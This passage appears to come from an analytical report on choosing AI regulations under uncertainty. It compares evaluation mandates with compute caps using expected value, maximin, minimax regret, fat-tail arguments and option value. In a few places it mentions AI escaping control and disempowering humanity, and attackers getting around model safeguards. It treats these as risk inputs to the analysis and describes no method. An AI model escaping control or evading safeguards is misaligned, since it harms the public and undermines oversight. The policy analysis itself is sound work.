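These surprises give an analyst good reason to put more weight on rapid progress. Using the two scenarios above, and treating every other future as slow, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent raises the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.31 to 0.77 percent. The share of the risk that the evaluation law has to remove falls from 0.38 to 0.15 percent. The cap's share stays at 27 or 28 percent, because the expected loss from delay rises along with the danger. Unless AI's danger is growing faster than its usefulness, news of rapid progress is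 a better argument for evaluations than for a cap.

Some evidence suggests that danger is growing faster. AI's hacking ability exceeded expectations within months, while GDP and employment have roughly matched forecasts. If that continued, the cap would look better than it does in the table. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue also beat forecasts. Customers usually value what they buy at more than its price, so AI's usefulness may be growing in ways that GDP doesn't yet show.

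The cyber results also change estimates of smaller harms. LEAP forecasters most often named either AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks as the likely cause of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An analyst estimating that risk should now assume higher success rates for attackers who can get around the safeguards. Evaluations will also cost more if a test takes five months to build and the next models solve it on the first try.

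None of this settles how dangerous very capable AI would be, the main point of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration described earlier. A sceptic who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054 was wrong by 28 years, but may still be right about the risk of extinction.

Faster progress also doesn't show how well a mandate would work. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so evaluators can find a dangerous ability before a model is released. But the safeguards were off, so the test couldn't measure whether they would stop a criminal. It also doesn't show what a developer would do if an evaluator found the safeguards inadequate. An analyst who raises the estimated probability of harm after such a result shouldn't change the estimate of the mandate's effectiveness without evidence about that too.

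### What a simulation adds and hides

When several inputs are uncertain, an analyst can give each a range, simulate thousands of random draws, and look at the spread of results. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, applies this method to the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once someone has built AGI. It uses a survey in which 42 people estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. The simulation instead picks one person's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six, and repeats this 5,000 times.

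About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more. Low answers have more influence than high ones when probabilities are multiplied. A single answer of 10 percent cuts the product to a tenth, and no later answer can raise it again, because no probability exceeds 100 percent.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulated worlds. An expected-benefit calculation needs the ordinary mean instead, as with the five experts earlier. Because the simulation draws its inputs independently, that mean stays close to the product of the inputs' averages, 18.7 percent, however wide the ranges are. The simulation is useful for its spread, which shows that most of the expected harm comes from a minority of worlds where the danger is severe.

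Drawing the estimate for each step from a different person can also hide a link between the steps. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10 percent chance and a pessimist gives each 90 percent. If the computer mixes their answers freely, the possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, which average 25 percent. If it keeps each person's answers together, the products are 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. There is a hint of this in the survey, where people who estimated the overall risk directly gave an average of 23.2 percent, higher than the 18.7 percent from the separate steps.

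The largest problem is that somebody has to invent the ranges. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of catastrophe by 2030 lies between 0.003 and 3 percent, with each factor of ten equally likely. The median is about 0.09 percent, but the mean is 0.43 percent, because values above 1 percent contribute two-thirds of the mean despite having only a one-in-six chance. Raising the top of the range from 3 to 10 percent, a change few readers would notice, increases the mean to about 1.2 percent.

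| Top of the range | Mean probability | Average net benefit of the evaluation law (removes 3% of the risk) | Average net benefit of the cap (removes 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.43% | +$40 billion | −$15 billion |
| 10% | 1.23% | +$122 billion | +$528 billion |

Changing one number, for which there is no data, turns the cap's average result from a small loss into an enormous gain. The share of draws in which the cap's benefits exceed its costs changes much less, from 27 to 38 percent. Running more draws doesn't solve this problem. Jones's simulation of safety spending uses ten million, but its results are only as good as the ranges behind them. An analyst who publishes a simulation should report both the average and the share of draws in which the mandate's benefits exceed its costs, and should show how the results change when the top of each range moves.

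### What better information is worth

An analyst can also calculate how much reducing the uncertainty would be worth. The calculation compares the best choice now with the choices the legislature would make after learning the answer. Information therefore has value in this sense only if it could change the decision.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 percent and the cap costs $310 billion. If safety research goes well, the cap removes 40 percent of the risk, for a net gain of $98 billion. If it goes badly, the cap removes 5 percent, for a net loss of $259 billion. The two outcomes are equally likely, so passing the cap loses $80.5 billion on average, and a legislature that has to decide today should reject it. If the legislature could learn in advance how the research would go, it would pass the cap only in the good case, for an average gain of $49 billion. It should therefore be willing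 to pay up to $49 billion to find out.

Real evidence is less reliable. If a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, the cap is worth $26.6 billion on average after a favourable result (0.8 × 98 − 0.2 × 259). Half of the results will be favourable, so the study is worth about $13 billion. If the study is right only 70 percent of the time, the cap still loses money on average after a favourable result. The legislature would then reject the cap whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing. In this example, evidence has to be right at least 73 percent of the time to be useful.

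The study also has to arrive in time. If the legislature waits for it and a later cap removes only 30 percent of the risk in the good case, the benefit is $306 billion, just short of the cost, so even a perfect study would come too late to justify the cap.

Information about the evaluation law is worth far less. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the law removes 3 percent of the risk and a 10 percent chance that it removes nothing. The law is worth passing despite this uncertainty, with an average gain of $23.5 billion. Learning the truth first would save the $4 billion cost one time in ten, so the information is worth $400 million. It would be worth more to a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe near the flip point.

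The most discussed question is not always the best one to study. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* finds that, among the steps that lead to AI escaping control, whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity best distinguishes safe worlds from dangerous ones. Knowing when AGI will arrive would help much less in telling them apart.

An evaluation law could produce information for a later decision about a cap. If its reports were as good as the 80 percent study, they would be worth about $13 billion, more than three times the law's assumed cost, even if evaluators never stopped a dangerous model. This estimate is optimistic, because evaluators mostly measure what models can do, while the case for the cap in the example depends on how well safety research works. The estimate also assumes that legislators would change their minds in response to the results. In a pilot survey, METR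 (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely they would think a rapid acceleration of AI progress after various hypothetical evaluation results. A legislature could ask its advisers the same kind of question before paying for a test, to find out whether any result would change their predictions enough to reverse the verdict.

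## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

Legislators often have to vote before better evidence arrives, and they may disagree about both the forecasts and the decision rule, the method for choosing a policy when nobody knows how things will turn out. One legislator might want the policy with the best average result, while another wants to avoid the worst outcome even if that requires large sacrifices. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes. A defender of a mandate therefore has to justify the decision rule as well as the forecasts.

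### Four rules and their origins

The formula used so far applies the expected value rule. The statistician Abraham Wald gave this rule a general form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The decision-maker weights an action's loss in each possible state of the world by that state's probability, and chooses the action with the smallest average loss.

Wald thought that in many problems the probabilities don't exist or nobody knows them. In those cases, choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest seemed reasonable to him. He called this rule minimax because he was measuring losses. People who measure gains call the same rule maximin, because it chooses the action with the best worst case. Writing about regulation usually uses that name.

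Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), instead measured loss as the gap between what a person gets and what they could have got if they had known the true state in advance. His rule, now called minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible gap is smallest.

A $1 bet at even money shows how maximin and Savage's minimax regret rule differ. Under maximin, declining is the better choice however good the chances of winning, because someone who declines can't lose anything. Under minimax regret, the two choices are equally bad, because someone who bets may end up $1 worse off than by declining, and someone who declines may miss winning $1. Minimax regret therefore recommends flipping a coin to decide.

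The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't specify which measure to take. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in 2006, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) sets out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under this version, the decision-maker should avoid the worst case when the threat is realistic and three conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and the other choices could lead to outcomes that people could hardly accept.

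Gardiner's example is a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, nearly everyone would take the $50 gamble.

### One table, three answers

Suppose AI is either dangerous or benign, and the legislature can do nothing, require evaluations or impose a compute cap. The losses below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the damage if AI is dangerous and the legislature does nothing.

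| | No mandate | Mandatory evaluations | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if AI is dangerous | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Loss if AI is benign | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance of danger | **1** | 1.49 | 25.05 |
| Largest loss | 100 | 50 | **30** |
| Largest regret | 70 | **20** | 25 |

At a 1 percent chance of danger, a legislator who uses expected value chooses no mandate, one who uses maximin chooses the cap, and one who uses minimax regret chooses evaluations. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy in the same state. If AI is dangerous, the best policy is the cap, and evaluations fall short of it by 20. If AI is benign, the best policy is no mandate, and the cap falls short of it by 25.

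Only expected value depends on the probability. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- **no mandate:** 100p
- **evaluations:** 50p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 49p
- **cap:** 30p + 25 × (1 − p) = 25 + 5p

Having no mandate and requiring evaluations are equally good when 100p = 1 + 49p, which gives p = 1/51, or about 2 percent. Requiring evaluations and imposing the cap are equally good when 1 + 49p = 25 + 5p, which gives p = 24/44, or about 55 percent. Evaluations are the best option between those two probabilities, so a legislator who puts the probability of danger at 3 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can both vote for them.

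Maximin compares policies only by their worst results. It would still favour the cap even if the cap's loss in the benign case rose from 25 to 49 and the chance of danger were one in a billion.

A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody wants can change its answer. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on AI, with a loss of 10 if AI is dangerous and 90 if it is benign. The ban is now the best policy in the dangerous state, so the largest regret from evaluations rises to 40, while the cap's stays at 25. The rule now ranks the cap above evaluations, although neither has changed and the ban's own largest regret is 90. An advocate of a cap could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal to the agenda. Savage's chapter of objections includes the complaint that the rule doesn't rank policies consistently, and by 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices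 of statistics.

### When the cap has a worst case of its own

In the table, a cap always helps if AI is dangerous, but a national cap could let a reckless rival build the dangerous system first. Suppose the losses in this state are 100 with no mandate, 50 with evaluations and 120 with the cap. These are now each option's largest losses, so maximin favours evaluations. Minimax regret does too, because the cap's largest regret rises to 70.

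Expected value weights the new state by its probability. For someone certain that AI is dangerous, the cap's loss is 30 if no rival takes the lead and 120 if one does. The expected loss is below 50 only if the chance of a rival taking the lead is under 22 percent, so a firm belief in the danger is not enough to justify the cap.

A critic of evaluations can add a state too. Suppose evaluators pass a dangerous model and developers then drop other precautions. In that state, the loss is 110 with evaluations, 100 with no mandate and 30 with the cap. The largest losses across all four states are then 100 with no mandate, 110 with evaluations and 120 with the cap, so maximin favours no mandate. Adding two believable states has changed the recommendation from the cap to evaluations and then to no mandate.

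A principle that forbade any policy with a possible loss of 100 would now forbid all three. Sunstein makes this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*, arguing that trying to be precautionary about everything would rule out every step, including doing nothing. Supporters of a cap who appeal to precaution usually apply it only to the danger from AI. If they also applied it to the danger from rivals, they would have to compare the two dangers, and would need at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

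### When precaution makes sense

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but describes conditions under which it is attractive. The 2024 article defends it against the common objection that only an infinitely cautious person would use it. Such a person would refuse a near-certain fortune because of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. In that example the odds are known, but Gardiner recommends maximin only when nobody can state them.

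When the odds are unknown, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. He imagines a new technology that could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or $10 million in net losses, with unknown odds. Maximin would require a ban, but that would be foolish because a country can absorb a $10 million loss. A ban would make sense if the technology could destroy the country and its possible gain were small.

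By these questions, precaution supports evaluations much more strongly than it supports the cap. In the original table, moving from no mandate to evaluations halves the worst loss and adds 1 to the loss if AI is benign. Moving from evaluations to the cap lowers the worst loss by another 20 but adds 24 more to the loss in the benign case. Rawls's condition that people care little about what they give up is plausible for evaluations but fails for the cap, because people who would miss a year of better medicine have good reason to care. Sunstein himself warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

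Sunstein admits that precautions hardly need a special principle when they cost almost nothing. People argue about the expensive ones, and for those the budget matters. He imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms that have up to a 90 percent chance of happening. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that are almost sure to happen.

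Complete ignorance about the odds is also rare. Sunstein distinguishes it from bounded uncertainty, in which people can agree on a range of probabilities but not on a number within it. In the original table, if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was between 3 and 50 percent, evaluations would be the best choice throughout the range and maximin would be unnecessary. If the agreed range were 0.1 to 10 percent, expected value would favour no mandate at 0.1 percent and evaluations at 10 percent. A legislator could then reasonably choose evaluations as a precaution, because compared with no mandate they would lower expected value by less than 1 at worst and raise it by more than 4 at best.

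Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against possible catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That is much easier to accept when the excess is an auditor's salary than when it is a year's delay to life-saving treatments.

### Weitzman's argument from fat tails

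The economist Martin Weitzman argued for precaution without giving up expected value. His argument depends on fat-tailed probability distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins (2022) gives the example of stock prices in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI. The largest monthly rise from 1871 to 2021 was 50.3 percent, but it would have been about 16 percent if monthly changes had followed a bell curve.

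Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that people learn how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of observations, few or none of them extreme. They therefore can't rule out that the true spread is much larger than it looks, and allowing for this gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail. Worse outcomes are less likely, but each further loss hurts people more as they approach destitution, and in Weitzman's model the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. When he adds up the possibilities, there is no limit to how much society should give up now for a little more consumption in the future. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

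To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a limit on how bad things can get, based on what people would pay to survive. On his assumptions, the largest share of its consumption that a society should give up to remove a risk of total catastrophe works out as:

**share = (p × λ) ÷ (1 + p × λ)**

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe and λ is the value of survival as a multiple of consumption. If p is 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, the share is 5/6, or Weitzman's figure of 83 percent. If λ is 100, roughly what people's own choices about risk imply, the share is 33 percent. Weitzman thought the larger value might suit the loss of a whole civilization, but nobody has a good way to measure it, so the answer is now finite but still depends on which λ somebody chooses.

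Weitzman concluded that anyone who leaves extreme outcomes out of a cost-benefit analysis should have to explain why. He didn't think small, imprecise probabilities should count as zero. He also admitted he didn't know how much extra caution his theorem called for, or how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of its possible remedies, such as nuclear power.

Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes besides climate change includes "runaway computer systems". He thought none of them as worrying as climate change, but said this might be little more than intuition. He did give reasons for two of them. Countless genetic combinations have already arisen in nature, so an engineered crop is unlikely to overrun wild plants, and astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. There is no such record for AI far more capable than people, and no known principle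 that limits the damage it could do, so by Weitzman's own test it belongs with climate change.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist who worked on climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) argues that the theorem assumes losing everything is infinitely bad. If so, and if $10 trillion would deflect a killer asteroid, the world should spend the money however small the chance of a collision, even if the probability had a million zeros after the decimal point. But societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

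The tail also has to be fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus describes the tail with a number k, which is lower when extreme losses are more common, and people's dislike of risk with α. The value of extra consumption becomes infinite only if α is at least k + 1. To estimate k, he examined economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1 percent of cases. Most of his estimates of k were around 4, and the most extreme collapses gave about 2.3. If k is 3, α must be at least 4, but Weitzman had used 2. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case that meets the condition.

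The economic data are weak reassurance about AI. A country that collapses can still trade with its neighbours, receive aid from them and copy their recovery. The sample doesn't include a catastrophe that hit every country at once, so k could be much lower for such events. The objection to infinite losses is stronger, because extinction is the worst thing AI could do to people now alive, and regulators would put a finite value on their lives. Even if losses are finite, an unlikely outcome can account for most of the expected loss, as it did in the earlier simulation.

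Nordhaus's most useful point for legislators is that Weitzman's theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies. A policy's value depends on how much it would change that future. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. The same holds for AI disasters that a mandate couldn't prevent, such as those caused by a foreign laboratory that evaluators can't enter. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend a mandate therefore still has to show that the mandate would prevent some of the extreme outcomes.

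### Can a legislature do without probabilities?

Phillips-Robins argues that agencies should put numbers on catastrophic risks and use cost-benefit analysis instead of the precautionary principle, with a written argument accompanying the analysis. The essay gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

The main objection is that deep uncertainty is "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". A pedestrian at a crossing can refuse to state the odds of being hit but still has to cross or wait, and either choice implies a view of the traffic. In the original table, a vote for evaluations fits an expected-value calculation only if the chance of danger is between 2 and 55 percent. This is a fair reply to a legislator who says that AI is too uncertain to put numbers on.

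But it doesn't follow that the legislator has any evidence for a number in that range. Sunstein answers the argument by pointing out that the reactions of his two Labradors, Snow and Finley, to cars and strangers also imply probabilities, yet nobody would base policy on them. Phillips-Robins replies that people can improve their estimates, and that the gut feelings behind precaution are no more reliable. This is true, but it supports using ranges and revising them, not treating the first number anyone writes down as a measurement.

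Phillips-Robins also argues that precaution gives absurd advice. In the example, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious danger to millions. Maximin would reject the drug. This is a decisive objection to using maximin for every purpose, but Gardiner's version would not apply here because the example includes a probability.

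A third argument is that maximin gives no guidance, because some chance of the worst case remains under every policy. This depends on how the analyst fills in the table. The loss of 50 for evaluations could be an average, if evaluators have an even chance of preventing a disaster with a loss of 100. An analyst who lists the possible outcomes separately would write 100 as the worst case for evaluations, and probably for the cap as well. Maximin then can't distinguish the three policies, even though evaluations halve the chance of disaster. Wald avoided this problem by averaging over the chance outcomes within each state, which requires probabilities for those outcomes. Anyone who uses maximin to choose between AI mandates therefore needs to know how well each one works, though not how likely the danger is.

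The essay is also persuasive about thresholds. Most defenders of precaution want to ignore far-fetched threats, which requires judging which threats are far-fetched. Phillips-Robins says that anyone with numbers good enough for this might as well use them for a full cost-benefit analysis. That goes a little too far, since it is easier to judge that a risk is above 2 percent than to estimate it precisely. But an expected-value calculation often requires only that kind of rough judgment too, so the two approaches may be closer in practice than either side suggests.

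### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Maximizing expected value can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a government can fund either clean-air measures that will certainly save 5,000 lives or a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people. The project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so it ranks higher. If the government also counts a quadrillion future people, the project ranks higher even if its chance of success is only one in 100 billion. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Its best-known form is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger gets money by promising an enormous reward that the victim can't quite rule out.

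Refusing to follow the arithmetic also raises a difficulty. Phillips-Robins starts with a policy that is certain to save one life. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more is better again. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of success falls to one in a million. Anyone who rejects the last policy has to say at which step a tiny drop in the odds began to outweigh an enormous gain.

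Phillips-Robins' practical answer is to give extravagant claims less belief. A claim to save 1,000 lives that has a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth 100 lives in expectation, while a claim to save 8 billion that has a one-in-10-billion chance is worth less than one. This is sensible advice for dealing with muggers, but somebody has to decide how quickly belief should fall as the stakes rise. If it falls fast enough, nobody would ever believe a true warning of a global catastrophe.

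How far this problem affects AI laws depends on whether people mean the probability of the catastrophe or the probability that a law prevents it. The median LEAP expert's 0.3 percent chance of a vast catastrophe by 2030 is not tiny in this sense, since insurers cover less likely events. But a law that removes 3 percent of that risk has only about a one-in-11,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. It will most likely save nobody from that catastrophe, unlike road safety rules, which give each driver a very small benefit but are almost certain to save somebody across millions of drivers.

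A legislature could ignore any chance below one in 10,000, and would then reject the law. But suppose ten separate laws each had a one-in-11,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe in a different way. The legislature would reject all ten if it considered them one at a time, yet might pass them as a single bill with a chance of about one in 1,100. Such a cut-off is a poor guide to policy because the outcome depends on how the drafters divide up their bills.

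Phillips-Robins's requirement for a written argument works better. Officials who rely on a small chance of an enormous benefit would also have to explain in ordinary terms why the policy should work. They could do this for an evaluation law, but not for the warning notices on data-centre doors. The written argument gives critics specific steps to challenge, though it won't supply the missing probability.

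### Policies that do acceptably under every forecast

A legislature can avoid choosing one forecast by looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably under every credible forecast even if it is never the best. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommended this approach in their 2003 study. Analysts test a proposed policy against many possible futures, find the ones where it does badly, revise it and test it again.

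With the original two-state table, the test can compare each policy's expected loss with that of the best policy at the same probability.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Shortfall with no mandate | Shortfall with evaluations | Shortfall with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.9 | 24.9 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.5 | 24.1 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 0 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 60.5 | 15.6 | 0 |

If the probability of serious danger is 55 percent or lower, evaluations are never more than 1 unit worse than the best policy. Few forecasters would put the probability higher than that over the life of a statute, so evaluations are a robust choice given these losses. Having no mandate is a safe choice only if the danger is unlikely, and the cap is safe only if the danger is at least about as likely as not.

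The result depends heavily on the assumption that evaluations halve the loss. Suppose they remove only 3 percent of it, as in the earlier example where voluntary programmes last. The loss if AI is dangerous is then 97, and a cost of 1 is justified only if the chance of danger is above 25 percent. Minimax regret now favours the cap, because the loss could be 67 higher under evaluations than under the cap.

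But a cost of 1 is also far too high for most real evaluation laws. If 100 stands for the $340 trillion loss used earlier, a $4 billion law costs about 0.001, and the 25 percent falls to 0.04 percent, the break-even point found earlier. Below that point, the country loses very little by having the law.

Mandatory evaluations are therefore robust in a limited sense. If AI is benign, they do little harm under almost any forecast, provided that releases don't have to wait for them. If AI is dangerous, they work acceptably only if evaluators find the danger and somebody acts on it. A law that prevents only 3 percent of a catastrophe's harm leaves people almost as badly off as they would be without it. A legislature that takes the high forecasts seriously would need something more, such as powers to act if the evaluations find a danger. Part of the law's value would then be its option value, which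 is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

### What a user of each rule has to believe

Wald showed that, under general conditions, maximin, which minimizes the worst loss, leads to the same choice as expected value with the least favourable probabilities. Maximin therefore doesn't remove the need for a forecast. In the original table, it leads to the same choice as expected value when AI is assumed certain to be dangerous. With the reckless rival added, the equivalent assumptions are that AI is certain to be dangerous and that the rival has at least a 22 percent chance of taking the lead.

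Minimax regret also implies a probability of danger if the legislature may choose by lottery, as Savage's version allows. In the original table, the best lottery gives evaluations a 57 percent chance and the cap a 43 percent chance, which lowers the largest expected regret from 20 to about 11. This choice is consistent with a 55 percent chance of danger, the point at which evaluations and the cap are equally good. A legislature is unlikely to choose AI policy by lottery, but the calculation shows how high a probability of danger is implicit in the rule.

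| Rule | What its user has to believe |
|---|---|
| Expected value | The probabilities are good enough to act on, and a small chance of preventing an enormous loss is worth its full mathematical value |
| Maximin | The list of possible disasters is complete, and their likelihood doesn't matter |
| Minimax regret | The list of policies is the right one, and a shortfall of 20 is equally bad whether or not AI is dangerous |
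| Gardiner's precautionary principle | The threat is realistic, nobody can estimate its probability, and people care little about what the precaution costs them |
| Robust choice | The true probability is within the range tested, and people agree on what counts as acceptable |

For a choice between evaluations and no mandate, expected value with an honest range of probabilities relies on more believable assumptions than the other rules do. If the range includes the probability at which the preferred option changes, precaution is a reasonable way to break the tie, because the evaluations cost so little. Judging a cap under any rule requires estimates of the danger, the value of what people would lose and the chance that a rival would take over. A supporter who uses maximin for the danger from AI and expected value for the danger from rivals is applying the rules inconsistently. So is an opponent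 who demands firm probabilities for an AI catastrophe but treats the mere possibility of losing a race with China as a reason to reject the cap.

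## Writing rules that change with the evidence

A legislature can usually amend or repeal a law, although the decision rules in the last section treat its vote as final. This power has option value, and a mistaken law does less damage if it is easy to correct. To make correction easy, drafters have to say in advance what evidence would change the law and who would judge that evidence.

### What it is worth to decide later

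Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, it will do $20 billion of damage in the first period and $100 billion in the second, when models are stronger. A compute cap prevents all damage in each period it applies, but costs $10 billion per period in delayed benefits. There is a 30 percent chance that the legislature will learn from ordinary events whether AI is dangerous before the second period. Evaluations cost $1 billion and raise that chance to 80 percent, but prevent no damage themselves.

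In the second period, a legislature that knows whether AI is dangerous imposes a cap only if it is, so its expected loss is a fifth of $10 billion, or $2 billion. A legislature that still doesn't know imposes the cap, because the cap's $10 billion cost is less than the $20 billion in expected damage without it.

| Choice in the first period | Expected loss, first period | Expected loss, second period | Total |
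|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | $10 billion | $7.6 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Wait | $4 billion | $7.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Evaluations | $5 billion | $3.6 billion | $8.6 billion |

If the legislature had to decide the policy for both periods today, its best plan would be no cap now and a cap later, which loses $14 billion. Keeping the later choice open is therefore worth $2.4 billion if the legislature only waits and $5.4 billion if it also requires evaluations. Like the study valued earlier, the evaluations are worth this much only because their results can change the later decision.

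The ranking changes if some of the harm is irreversible. Suppose that, without a cap, a developer might publish its model's weights in the first period, and no later cap could then prevent the damage. If publication is certain, evaluations lose $25 billion in total and waiting loses $24 billion, so the immediate cap is best. The immediate cap is best whenever the chance of publication is above about 55 percent.

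Laws can be hard to reverse too. Companies that have already paid to comply may oppose a repeal that would help new competitors, and agencies defend their budgets. A cap passed today that was certain to stay in force for both periods would cost $20 billion, and would be justified only if the chance of publication were above about 70 percent. If the chance is between 55 and 70 percent, the legislature should pass a cap that it can lift but reject a permanent one.

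In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. The American Enterprise Institute's *The value of waiting* uses this idea to argue that legislators should often hold back and see where problems arise. That is good advice when waiting does little harm and legislators learn from it. But in the example, legislators learn more while waiting if evaluations are done, and the option to prevent the harm disappears once the weights are public. An option can also disappear because somebody else acts first. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are both speeding up. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears being second.

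*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) applies the same theory to the regulation itself. It treats a rule as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Officials would have to keep checking whether the rule works and be willing to reopen the decision. Gibson and Tang also think that the possibility of near-existential harm justifies erring on the side of caution, so their advice is nearly the opposite of AEI's. The theory alone doesn't show which advice is right, because that depends on whether the harm or the law is harder to undo.

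Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and Christoph Winter argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the institutions they would need to regulate very advanced AI, an approach called "radical optionality" (Bullock, 2026). The light mandate in the example fits this approach because it mainly gives the government more information.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

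How long to wait depends on where the evidence comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, people learn about the risk as time passes, however much or little they use the technology. If AI is dangerous, there is some chance each year of a visible warning, so a year without one is mildly reassuring. With p as the chance that AI is dangerous and w as the yearly chance of a warning if it is, the chance after a quiet year is:

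**p × (1 − w) ÷ (1 − p × w)**

If p starts at 20 percent and w is 50 percent, p falls to about 11 percent after one quiet year, 6 percent after two and 3 percent after three. If advertisers can tolerate a risk of up to 15 percent, banks 10 percent and power grids 5 percent, advertisers should start using AI after one quiet year, banks after two and power grids after three.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is "gradual and convex", starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because more of what is at stake lies in the future, when people will know more. Firms that don't pay for the damage adopt the technology too soon. The ideal remedy is a different tax for each sector, but where that is impractical, a government can help by keeping the technology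 out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Years without an incident are reassuring only if the danger would give a warning. If w is zero, p stays at 20 percent no matter how many such years pass.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the advice can reverse when regulators learn from real use. They then learn nothing from a delay, while faster adoption reveals harms sooner. The case for speed is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem. For example, an AI medical adviser might have a hidden fault that hurts one user in a million. The fault would take over eight years on average to appear with 10,000 new users a month, but about a month with a million. About one person would be hurt before anyone noticed in either case, so a slow release wouldn't reduce the harm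 and would keep a useful product from many people.

AEI describes a rule that prevented this kind of learning. The law once required a man with a flag to walk ahead of every road locomotive, so people came to expect slow machines. After the rule ended, they failed to get out of the way in time.

But the argument for speed depends on the first accident being small and the response being quick. If officials need a month to withdraw the medical adviser, the fast release is expected to hurt about one more person in that time, and the slow release only about 0.01. If the first accident is an engineered pandemic, nobody will be able to use the lesson. Gans's argument is therefore a good reason to let people use AI for ordinary tasks, where harms are frequent and small, but a poor reason to learn about catastrophes in the same way.

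### Testing before release, and why a tax falls short

A government can make a company pay for the damage its product causes instead of limiting how the company sells it. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines why this tax fails when developers and regulators disagree about the danger.

In their model, a developer can offer an AI product to a limited number of people in the first period and to everyone, or nobody, in the second. Leaving out the harm that users do to themselves, general release is good for society if:

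**u ≥ (N + 1) × h**

Here u is what each user gains, h is the expected harm that each extra user does to every other person, and N is the number of households. The 1 stands for the developer, who lives in the same society and is harmed too. Without regulation, the developer considers only its own share of the harm and releases the product whenever u is at least h.

A tax equal to the actual damage, collected afterwards, solves the problem if everyone agrees about h. But suppose a user gains $10 and the regulator expects each user to do $12 of harm to others, while the developer expects only $4. The developer expects to come out $6 ahead after tax, so it releases a product that the regulator expects to do net harm. (For a catastrophe, the tax has a further problem, since no company could pay it.)

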